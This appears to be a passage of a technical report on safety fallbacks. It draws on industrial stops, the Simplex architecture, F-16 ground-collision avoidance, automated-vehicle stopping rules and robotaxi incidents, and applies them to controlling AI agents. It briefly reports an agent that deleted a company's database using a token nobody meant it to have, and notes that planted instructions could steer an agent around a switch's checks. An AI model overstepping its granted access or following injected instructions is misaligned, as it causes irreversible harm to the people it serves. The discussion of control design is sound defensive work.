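| 2 | Stop under control and keep the power on | Pause and keep the agent's state | The agent starts again too soon |

Cutting the power at once isn't always the quickest way to make a machine safe. A machine without power may coast, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to keep clear until the machine has stopped. A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the machine down before cutting the power.

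wenglor's *Stop Category* describes category 1 as a delayed disconnection and allows it in an emergency. Category 2 is only for changing the machine's operating mode, because the motors still have power and could move again. Similarly, pausing an agent is reasonable while the controller asks a person a question. If the agent may be dangerous, the controller should also suspend its access.

For a category 1 stop, the controller should set a deadline. It might give the agent 60 seconds to finish a batch, then revoke its access whether or not it has reported finishing. Without a deadline, an agent that is stuck or keeps finding more to do could delay the stop indefinitely.

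Removing power from a robot arm eventually stops all its movements, but ending an agent's process doesn't stop any work it has already asked other systems to do. Killing the agent that deleted PocketOS's database a second after it sent the command would not have stopped the deletion, because Railway was already carrying it out. A full stop for an agent has to include cancelling its outstanding requests and scheduled jobs, and stopping any other agents it has started.

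A machine's builders also know which switch cuts its power, whereas an agent may have access through several keys, including some that nobody meant to give it. At PocketOS, the token that the agent had found would still have worked if the company had revoked only the keys on its list.

Software is easier to stop than machinery in one respect. An abrupt stop in the middle of a database transaction can leave the data intact, whereas a robot arm that loses power may drop what it was carrying.

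### How Simplex decides when to take over

A well-prepared fallback is useless if it takes over too late. The Simplex architecture deals with this by pairing a capable system that nobody fully trusts with a simple one that engineers have verified. Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* set out the idea. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, describes it as a way to keep one algorithm's safety while gaining another's features.

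Simplex has a main program, a backup and a switch. The switch is the controller in this arrangement, and it works as follows:

1. The main program proposes its next action.
2. The switch works out where that action could lead before the backup could take effect.
3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from there, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the switch rejects the action and the backup takes over.
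5. Once the system has settled, the switch may return control to the main program.

The switch can allow a clumsy or plainly wrong action by the main program as long as the backup could still recover, so it doesn't need to test whether the action is good. This is a big advantage when nobody can define correct behaviour, or when a monitor can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual but sensible choice.

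*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it is within all the safety limits, and recoverable if the backup can start from it and keep the system within those limits from then on. A car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the car can't brake in time. The switch to the backup therefore has to happen at the edge of the recoverable states, well before the system breaks a safety limit.

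Let x be the current state, R the set of recoverable states, and T the longest time that could pass between this check and the backup taking effect if the switch waits until the next check. The main program can stay in charge only while:

every state it could reach from x within time T is in R

Working out every reachable state may take too long. A common shortcut is to find the distance d from x to the edge of R, and the fastest speed v at which the state can change. The switch then leaves the main program in charge only while:

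d > v × T

Assuming that the system is always heading for the edge as fast as it can makes the switch act early. Engineers also have to know where the edge of R is. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) explains that a fixed, simple shape is quick to check but leaves out many states from which the backup could recover. The backup may take over unnecessarily in any of those states.

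The system can compute a safe path as it runs instead of mapping R in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a version that always keeps the latest safe path it has found and can return to it at any moment. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) also uses checks during operation, but does not require engineers to verify the backup beforehand.

The guarantee depends on both the switch and the backup working. An operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that runs the switch and the backup on a separate chip from the main program.

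Running a backup on separate hardware doesn't protect against a flaw it shares with the main program. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), ordinary duplication is vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in systems built with machine learning. A backup should therefore use a different method or different sensors. For a language-model agent, a second copy of the same model is a weak backup because it may misread an instruction in the same way. A short script that restores the old database is easier to test and doesn't have to interpret the instruction.

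The system also needs a rule for handing control back. If the switch returns control as soon as the danger passes, the main program may cause the same problem again, and rapid switching can make a machine unstable even when it is stable under either program alone. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires the backup to stay in control for a minimum time. NASA's guide is stricter and doesn't allow a spacecraft to resume a cancelled sequence by itself.

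### Fitting the response into the time available

The time T in the Simplex condition covers everything that has to happen before the backup takes effect. ISO 26262 sets a limit on a similar period for cars. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, give the standard's definition of the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI): the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the system must detect the fault and reach a safe state within that interval. If you split the reaction into deciding and acting, the requirement is:

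detection + decision + execution < FTTI

Each part should be the longest time it could take, because the system has to be in time even when everything is slow.

Suppose the agent in the database move writes to a disk that the company's ordering system also uses. If the disk fills up, customers can't place orders. The agent can write at most 3 GB a minute, and the backup is a script that blocks the agent's writes. The times below are invented.

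| Stage | Longest time | Space the agent could use |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: wait for the next check | 60 seconds | 3.0 GB |
| Detection: read the results | 10 seconds | 0.5 GB |
| Decision | 20 seconds | 1.0 GB |
| Execution: block the writes | 30 seconds | 1.5 GB |
| Total | 120 seconds | 6.0 GB |

A fault then makes the agent write the same batch repeatedly at full speed. If the disk has 9 GB free at that point, it could fill up in 180 seconds, which is the FTTI. The response takes at most 120 seconds, so it finishes in time. The script needs 30 seconds to work, so it must start no later than 150 seconds after the fault.

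To reduce false alarms, the company might want the monitor to raise a flag only after finding the problem in two checks in a row. ISO's vocabulary notes that counting errors this way makes detection take longer. Here it adds 60 seconds, which brings the total to 180 seconds and leaves no margin. Asking a person who takes 20 minutes to reply would be safe only if the disk had more than 65 GB free when the fault began.

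The Simplex condition gives a rule that doesn't require diagnosing the fault. A state is recoverable if the disk has more than 1.5 GB free, because the agent could use that much while the script takes effect. The agent could use another 4.5 GB in the other 90 seconds. The switch should therefore run the script at the first check that finds 6 GB or less free, whatever the agent is doing.

This rule will sometimes block a healthy agent, for example one that would have finished with 4 GB to spare. Checking every 10 seconds instead of every 60 would lower the threshold from 6 GB to 3.5 GB and let that agent finish. A faster response gives more protection and causes fewer unnecessary takeovers, because the switch can safely happen later.

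The calculation fails if the company is wrong about how fast the disk is filling. If another program also starts writing 3 GB a minute, a disk with 6 GB free will be full in one minute, before the script can run. The script might also fail if it needs to write a log to the same disk before it blocks anything.

Even for cars, the FTTI is partly a matter of judgement. Jones and colleagues note that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but decide subjectively when the hazardous event begins. They propose scoring the danger from 0 to 100, using factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility, and ending the interval when the score passes a threshold, though people would still have to choose that threshold.

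### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has tested this kind of late takeover in fighter aircraft since the 1980s. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* uses it as an example of a Simplex backup, with the pilot in the role of the main program.

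Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and then pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It compares that path with a profile of the highest ground ahead, taken from a digital map. If any part of the path touches the ground, Auto GCAS carries out the roll and pull-up. Because the system checks whether its one recovery manoeuvre would still work, it doesn't need a map of every recoverable state.

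Earlier systems only warned the pilot, and they had to do so early enough for the pilot to react. Griffin and colleagues report that this caused so many unnecessary warnings that pilots learned to ignore them. A warning also can't help a pilot who has lost consciousness. An automatic system doesn't have to allow for human reaction time, so it can wait to take over until the pilot can no longer avoid the crash.

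The developers of Auto GCAS measured how long it should wait before taking over. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe flights in which test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. From these flights, the developers worked out the earliest moment at which pilots would not consider a takeover a nuisance. Auto GCAS has to act between that moment and the last one at which the strongest possible pull-up would just clear the ground, an interval called the "nuisance budget".

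Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent crashes. It stays inactive if a recovery might conflict with either of the first two. The developers chose this order knowing that pilots can switch the system off and lose its protection. They aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past.

Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, describes a rescue in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at more than 8 g and the aircraft dropped below 4,400 feet within seconds. The aircraft was less than four seconds from the ground when it rolled upright and climbed at 5 g.

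The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system, and neither figure includes crashes it failed to prevent. Still, cases like the unconscious student's are strong evidence, because nobody else could have recovered the aircraft.

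Evidence on unnecessary takeovers is more limited. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, quotes a pilot whose unit had three in 1,000 hours of flying. Pilots also complained about takeovers during strafing, when they deliberately dive towards a target.

A version for small civilian aircraft had far more unnecessary takeovers. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, found that it prevented 98.5% of crashes in more than 60,000 simulated situations. They then ran it on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, totalling over 3,000 hours. It would have taken over unnecessarily on more than 30% of those flights, or about 800 flights per 1,000 hours.

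The comparison with the F-16 is rough because one figure comes from a single pilot's account and the aircraft are very different. Many of the civilian takeovers also happened near airports, where pilots fly towards the ground to land. But the two versions offer almost the same protection in theory, and few pilots would leave the civilian one switched on. Anyone testing a fallback for an agent should likewise run it on a large sample of ordinary, successful tasks as well as failures.

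A recovery that starts at the last moment also leaves no room for interference. The test team at first let pilots override the recovery at any time. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, the team then found that even a slight push in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum height. An AI agent's controller must likewise either stop the agent from acting while the fallback runs or start the fallback earlier to allow for what the agent might do.

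### Why the last moment is hard to find for a software agent

Auto GCAS works because its developers know how an F-16 moves and where the ground is. Developers lack equivalent knowledge for an agent that works with live databases, websites and other people's software.

The distance rule works only if there is a limit on how fast the system's state can change. An aircraft takes time to lose 4,000 feet, but an agent can delete a database with one command. No margin is wide enough to prevent that, so the switch has to check each action before it runs. Anthropic's reviewer does this for the company's coding agent, but it relies on a language model's judgement instead of a set of states proved to be recoverable, so it misses some dangerous actions.

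The switch also needs information about the current state. For the database move, that includes the contents of both databases, the age of the backups, the jobs waiting to run, and what customers and employees have done since the move began. Some of this information is in systems the company can't see.

A recoverable state can become unrecoverable while the agent does nothing. A hotel booking may be refundable until midnight, and Railway lets a customer undo a deletion for 48 hours. A controller that pauses an agent to be safe may therefore miss the last chance to undo the agent's work.

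A company can rarely prove that its backup will work, because the backup usually depends on outside services that can change without notice. NASA's guide reports numerous cases in which a supposedly redundant spacecraft system failed to switch to its backup, even though engineers control every part of a spacecraft. A company can at least rehearse the fallback regularly, including the switch itself.

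Traditional fault protection also makes assumptions that may not hold for agents. NASA's guide doesn't require designers to plan for more than one fault at a time or to protect against sabotage. Auto GCAS guards against a fixed hazard, the ground, but an attacker who controls an agent through planted instructions could look for actions that the switch doesn't check.

Developers can still apply the condition to part of an agent's work. They can give the agent a list of permitted actions, each shown to be reversible, and have the switch block all others. The list resembles the fixed shapes that engineers use for R. Checking an action against it is quick, but the switch will block some harmless actions.

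They can also measure one quantity that determines whether the fallback still works. Just after the database switch, the company could return to the old database if employees re-entered the new orders by hand. Suppose they can re-enter at most 200 orders, customers place up to 10 a minute, and the return takes five minutes. The controller then has to start the return by the 150th order, which could arrive as soon as 15 minutes after the switch.

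## How automated vehicles choose where and how to stop

The difficult part of a car's fallback is choosing where to stop. A car can nearly always stop, which makes its fallback look simpler than an aircraft's or a spacecraft's, but if it stops in the middle lane of a motorway, another vehicle may hit it within minutes. Stopping on the hard shoulder takes it out of the traffic.

### What the terms mean

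SAE International, an engineers' association, defines the vocabulary of driving automation, including its levels, in J3016. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person has to take over when prompted. At Levels 4 and 5, the system has to deal with problems itself.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers designed the system for, such as particular roads, weather or times of day. A system built for dry motorways leaves its domain when it starts to snow or the car reaches a town. If that happens, or a fault affects the driving, a person or the system has to perform a fallback. The fallback can end in a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip.

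The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading because its definition requires only a stop that reduces the risk, not the least risky stop available. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) follows Stolte and colleagues in distinguishing the term from "safe state". A car stopped in a live lane may be in a minimal risk condition and still face more risk than people would accept.

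J3016 has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for a controlled stop that the vehicle makes without the driving system. The vehicle makes this stop if a fault has completely disabled the system, or if a Level 3 user has ignored a takeover request for a long time.

The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings the vehicle to its stop. The main standard for it, ISO 23793-1 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2024), covers light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. The system starts the manoeuvre when a component fails, when the vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain, or when a Level 3 user doesn't take over.

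The manoeuvre is a last resort, so a vehicle that can still drive, or that only needs to wait for conditions to improve, doesn't begin it. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system can't return to normal driving by itself. The vehicle should aim for the safest achievable stop rather than the quickest, so it shouldn't simply brake hard. It may break traffic rules in the process, for example by stopping in a lane.

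ISO left out how a system should detect failures and decide to start the manoeuvre, because the industry hasn't agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. The standard therefore helps a controller choose between stops, but doesn't help it decide whether to stop.

### The types of manoeuvre

An early proposal for the standard, BSI's *ISO/TC 204 N 4732, ISO/NP 23793-1 Intelligent transport systems*, defines five types of manoeuvre by where the vehicle stops and whether it steers. The table's last column adds what a vehicle would need for each.

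| Type | Where the vehicle stops | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Straight stop | Straight ahead, without steering | Brakes |
| 2. In-lane stop | In its own lane | Brakes, steering and the position of the lane |
| 3. Adjacent-lane stop | In the next lane | The same, and a view of the traffic in that lane |
| 4. Shoulder stop | On the shoulder | The same, and a clear shoulder within reach |
| 5. Parking-lane stop | In a parking lane | The same, and a free space within reach |

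The published edition divides the types into traffic-lane stops and road-shoulder stops, with no separate group for parking lanes, so its list may differ from the proposal's. It sets detailed requirements and tests only for the straight stop and the in-lane stop.

The types further down the table usually leave the vehicle in a better place, but they need more of the vehicle to keep working for longer. A straight stop needs the least, but a car that brakes without steering on a bend leaves its lane.

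### What the choice depends on

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) uses a simpler division. A vehicle should leave traffic and park if it can still steer, brake, drive and detect what is around it. Otherwise, it should make a controlled stop in its path. After some faults, spare equipment lets the vehicle finish the trip without either maneuver, though perhaps more slowly or only on certain roads.

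A vehicle with a broken axle can't park. A vehicle may also be unable to park if its steering or brakes don't respond correctly to commands, or if several sensors give conflicting readings. Even a working vehicle may have to stop in its lane if a flood or a fallen tree blocks the road and there is no free shoulder.

A vehicle can also run out of time to reach a stopping place. If its main power supply fails, stop-and-go traffic may keep it from reaching the side of the road before its reserve power runs out. If it has four minutes of power left, it shouldn't head for an exit six minutes away. It also has to keep enough power to brake from its current speed, and once stopped, it should stay still without using any power.

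A second failure during the fallback can change where or how the vehicle should stop. ISO's standard has a clause on switching from one type of manoeuvre to another. In 2019, the Consortium asked standards developers for criteria on when a vehicle should stop in its path instead of continuing to try to park. It also recommended that vehicles remain able to make a controlled stop throughout the fallback, which matters most when the preferred stop takes a long time to reach.

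### A failure on the motorway

Suppose an automated car is in the middle lane of a motorway at 110 km/h when dirt covers its front sensor and cuts its view ahead from 200 metres to 60. Its designers require a view of at least 100 metres on motorways, so the car has left its operational design domain and can't finish the trip. These numbers are invented.

The car first slows to 72 km/h. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared (m/s²), it travels 10 metres before braking and 50 while braking. The total, 60 metres, is exactly as far as it can see. At 110 km/h, it would have needed about 132 metres to stop.

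The car's steering, brakes and remaining sensors still work, and the shoulder is clear, so that is the best place to stop. To get there, the car has to cross the slow lane, where another car is approaching from behind at 90 km/h.

Before changing lanes, the automated car should work out what would happen if it had to stop halfway. It would travel 50 metres while braking. The driver behind, reacting in 1.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², would travel 100 metres, so the gap between them must be more than 50 metres when the lane change begins. The traffic behind in the middle lane needs enough room too. If the gap is only 40 metres, the car should stay in its lane and wait for a larger one. Simplex applies this condition to every action, with the straight stop as the backup.

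The gap grows to 80 metres and the car starts to move over. As it crosses the line between the lanes, the steering fails, leaving the wheels straight and the car pointing two degrees towards the shoulder. The car can no longer make any stop that needs steering, including one that follows the lane, so only the straight stop is left.

The car can still choose how hard to brake:

| Braking | Distance forward | Distance sideways | Where the car ends up |
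|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 50 metres | 1.7 metres | In the slow lane |
| 2 m/s² | 100 metres | 3.5 metres | Partly on the shoulder |

The car should brake at 4 m/s² and stop in the slow lane with its hazard lights on, because it can detect obstacles only 60 metres ahead. If it braked more gently, it could hit something that was out of range when it started to brake. If another sensor showed that the next 100 metres were clear, gentler braking would be better because the car would stop in a better place and the driver behind would have more time.

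The car stops in a worse place than planned, but it had already checked that it could stop there without being hit by the car behind. A second steering motor, like the one in Stolte and colleagues' example, could have steered it to the shoulder even at reduced force.

### Stopping without looking

The checks in this example require information about the car's surroundings. An earlier study, which shares several authors with Brettin and colleagues' article, simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The simulations varied how hard the vehicle braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted. Under the study's assumptions, straight-line braking could be unsafe.

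In the 2026 article, Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre doesn't minimise risk if the vehicle makes it without analysing its surroundings. The vehicle may still end up in a minimal risk condition, but any other manoeuvre might have led to one too. To reduce the risk on purpose, the vehicle has to perceive the road and compare possible paths.

Their main example is an automated car that reaches roadworks it can't handle and asks a remote operator to drive it through. If the connection drops halfway, the operator can't steer the car, and the driving system is outside the conditions it was designed for. The car could hit a worker if it keeps moving, or be hit from behind if it brakes as hard as it can. J3016 offers little help, because it leaves the loss of a remote connection to the failure mitigation strategy and gives stopping in lane as an example of such a strategy.

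Companies currently decide where to allow remote driving mainly by the quality of the mobile network. Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection. They propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated on-board system could carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the operator. The vehicle would then have a planned response to a lost connection wherever it is driven remotely.

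A company could limit an AI agent in the same way, letting it work unattended only on the parts of the database move for which the company had tested the fallback script. An employee would do the other parts or stand by to take over from the agent.

A blind stop is sometimes the best one available. If a swarm of insects covers several sensors at once, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium prefers that the vehicle stop in its path rather than roll on until it hits something. The Consortium classes this as failure mitigation, not as a minimal risk condition, so it doesn't contradict Brettin and colleagues. A blind stop is defensible after a rare failure that has disabled every better option, but it is a poor plan for something as common as a dropped connection.

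### Why engineers want a hierarchy of stops

If a single definition of a minimal risk condition covers stopping both in a parking space and in the middle lane of a motorway, a developer can satisfy it with the more dangerous stop. Gyllenhammar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, argue for a hierarchy of these conditions because a vehicle can lose different abilities during a trip. A vehicle that has lost its long-range view may still reach a car park, but one that has lost its steering can't.

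In a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, recalls that he also proposed a hierarchy of stopping places. It runs from stopping in place, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or a hospital's emergency entrance. The best place can depend on who is in the car, as the hospital example shows.

Smith's second proposal was to split the minimal risk condition in two. The attainable condition is the best stop the vehicle can reach given everything that has gone wrong. The expected condition is the best stop it could reach if its driving system worked perfectly, given the state of the road and the rest of the vehicle.

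| What happened | Attainable stop | Expected stop | Has the driving system failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | In the lane | In the lane | No |
| A blizzard blocks a narrow road | In the lane | In the lane | No |
| A collision with a deer destroys key sensors | In the lane | On the shoulder | Yes |

In all three cases the car stops in the lane, which may have been the best it could do. A working driving system would have done better only after the collision with the deer. Smith wants that case to count as a failure, though he doesn't necessarily blame the developer, since no system is perfect.

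Smith argues that Level 4 loses its meaning without this distinction. A Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If that condition is whatever stop the system can manage, a system that can only stop in its lane always succeeds, and a developer could call it Level 4. Under his definition, the car has to stop out of traffic unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

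A drawback, which Smith admits, is that people have to decide which parts belong to the driving system and which to the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator could belong to either. If it counts as part of the vehicle, people expect less of the driving system when the actuator fails, so a developer has a reason to count more parts as the vehicle's.

A ranking also doesn't show how much better one place is than another. For that, an operator needs to know how often vehicles stop in each place, how risky it is to stand there and how long they stay. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of collisions:

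collisions per year = stops per year × collisions per hour stopped × hours per stop

The table applies this to an imaginary fleet of robotaxis.

| Place | Stops per year | Collisions per hour stopped | Hours per stop | Collisions per stop | Collisions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live lane | 10 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Shoulder | 200 | 0.0005 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Car park | 300 | 0.00001 | 6 | 0.00006 | 0.02 |

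An hour stopped in a live lane is 40 times as dangerous as an hour on the shoulder, but twice as many collisions happen on the shoulder because cars stop there more often and wait longer. If the company collected cars from the shoulder within half an hour, collisions there would fall from 0.20 to 0.05 a year. Collecting cars that quickly might be easier than preventing the ten stops in live lanes.

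For a single car, the relevant column is collisions per stop. Reaching the shoulder instead of stopping in the lane reduces the expected number of collisions by 0.009, so it is worth trying if the extra driving adds less than 0.9% collision risk, including the chance that something else fails on the way. With a damaged steering system, the added risk could easily be higher, and the car should then stop where it is.

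The same calculation applies to an agent's fallbacks. In the database move, locking both databases stops all orders, but it may do less harm than returning everyone to the old database if employees can end the lock within two minutes and the return takes an hour.

### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported. The rules are in two texts with a shared technical foundation. UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, which are likely to include the EU's members, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether to put the template into law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated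 Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries concerned on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) already sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles.

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force as of May 2026. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, countries in the wider group should start the process of adopting all or part of the proposed regulation, or tell the UN why they can't.

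The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" where SAE and ISO use "minimal risk condition". "Mitigated" suits a stop that only has to reduce the risk. *ADS* (2026), from the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a May 2026 drafting proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in an annex of Regulation 185. The website also lists a similar change to the global template in June.

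The fallback requirements depend on whether the system needs a person to take over. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two classes of system. An ADSF-1 system has a fallback user, and if that person doesn't respond, the vehicle must go to a mitigated risk condition by itself. An ADSF-2 system has no fallback user and must always handle the fallback without a person.

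The wording still has gaps. In September, four countries and a road-safety group proposed stating explicitly that an ADSF-1 system must perform the fallback when there is too little time to hand over control (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Otherwise, the car could pass control to someone who isn't ready for it. The drafters also dropped an explanation of how the two classes' fallbacks should differ, because they had not worked that out (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

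The rules let manufacturers decide almost everything about where and how a vehicle should stop. The requirements cover when a vehicle needs to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up, according to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and perhaps the hazard lights. The guidance gives unranked examples, ranging from stopping in the lane to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking space.

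This fits the rules' general approach. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring after vehicles go on sale and on a safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that the system is safe. The manufacturer has to describe how the system responds to failures, including its fallbacks and backup equipment. A good assessor could use that description to ask why a car would stop in a lane when it could have reached the shoulder. But assessors in different countries may accept different answers, since the rules give them no common ranking.

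The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US car industry group, supported adopting the template but objected that its general standard, the performance of "a competent and careful human driver", can't yet be measured. It also questioned a draft requirement that a vehicle stay still after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move, because help may take a long time to arrive in much of the United States. Staying still would have been right for the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision in 2023, but it could leave a car with minor damage stopped for a long time in a fast lane, where another vehicle could hit it.

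Monitoring may also miss badly chosen stops. Manufacturers have to report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out in April 2026 that manufacturers don't have to report a vehicle that reaches this condition in an unsafe place, and that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place. A car that stops just beyond a blind bend could count as a success unless someone hits it. To compare manufacturers by expected collisions, regulators would also need to know where each car stopped and for how long.

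The drafters have left these questions for a second phase. Canada has proposed listing the lane, the shoulder and a parking space as possible stopping places. It has also proposed requiring the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it. The UK has asked how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what a manufacturer must do afterwards. The new working group holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and must deliver its drafts by January 2029.

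## When the stop itself did harm, and how a stopped vehicle restarts

A fallback can hurt people even when a vehicle carries it out as its developers intended. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi stopped after a collision and then moved again with a pedestrian underneath it. In 2025, robotaxis in the same city waited at dark traffic lights for remote advice, and a few held up an ambulance and fire crews.

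### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light next to a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a pedestrian was crossing against the signal. The pedestrian crossed the robotaxi's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit the pedestrian and threw them into the robotaxi's path.

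In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the next few seconds from an investigation report that Cruise commissioned. Times in the table start at the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane. Braking now would avoid any contact, but the car speeds up slightly. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. Its software classifies this as a side impact. |
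| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging the pedestrian. |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because the pedestrian's body resists the movement. |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, which slows it down. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on. |

The software misclassified the collision as a scrape along the side of the car, for which pulling over is a sensible response because it clears the lane. It diagnosed the impact from its tracking of nearby objects just beforehand, and it had last classified the pedestrian correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact. The car's own body then hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. The fallback therefore relied on the same faulty picture of the scene as the driving did.

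One camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. An error in the car's map also contributed to the movement, but the investigators found no hardware or software failure.

The degraded mode stopped the car even though the software never detected that the car had trapped someone. The mode responded to the slipping wheel, so the error in the camera and lidar tracking didn't affect it. Without this mode, the car might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet.

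Staying put would have been safer. The street's speed limit was 25 mph, and Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a brief wait for their advice is justified after a collision. Developers should require a clear account of where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone who might be under the car, before it moves.

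Remote assistants can also misjudge a crash. Twenty minutes after this one, Cruise's incident team still classed it as a minor collision, based on information from the remote assistance centre. But if the car had stayed still, people would at least have had time to correct the mistake without the car making the injuries worse. Emergency crews arrived within eight minutes and asked the assistants to keep the car where it was.

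Koopman suggests that public pressure may have influenced the design, because Cruise had faced heavy criticism for robotaxis that blocked traffic. Clearing the lane quickly reduces that common and visible problem, but after a collision it can make a survivable mistake much worse.

An AI agent's fallback can likewise rely on false information. Suppose a status file in the database move wrongly lists customers as still using the old database. A fallback script that relies on this file might discard the new database, along with the morning's orders. If the controller instead blocks changes to both databases, orders stop, but nobody loses data while an employee checks which database customers are using.

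### The San Francisco blackout

Waiting for remote advice would have helped after the Cruise crash, but it blocked the streets during a power cut on 20 December 2025.

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can cross. The assistant advises the car but doesn't drive it. The robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

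A month later, Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission more detail. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. The cars in the affected area had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose well above usual. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back.

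Over those 11 hours, the company recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. In more than 96% of them, the car later drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. The total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of the dark lights.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. It also reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

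Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and in at least one case emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told city officials that the surge in requests from cars had delayed answers on the hotline, so the same surge that left cars blocking streets also slowed the procedure for clearing them.

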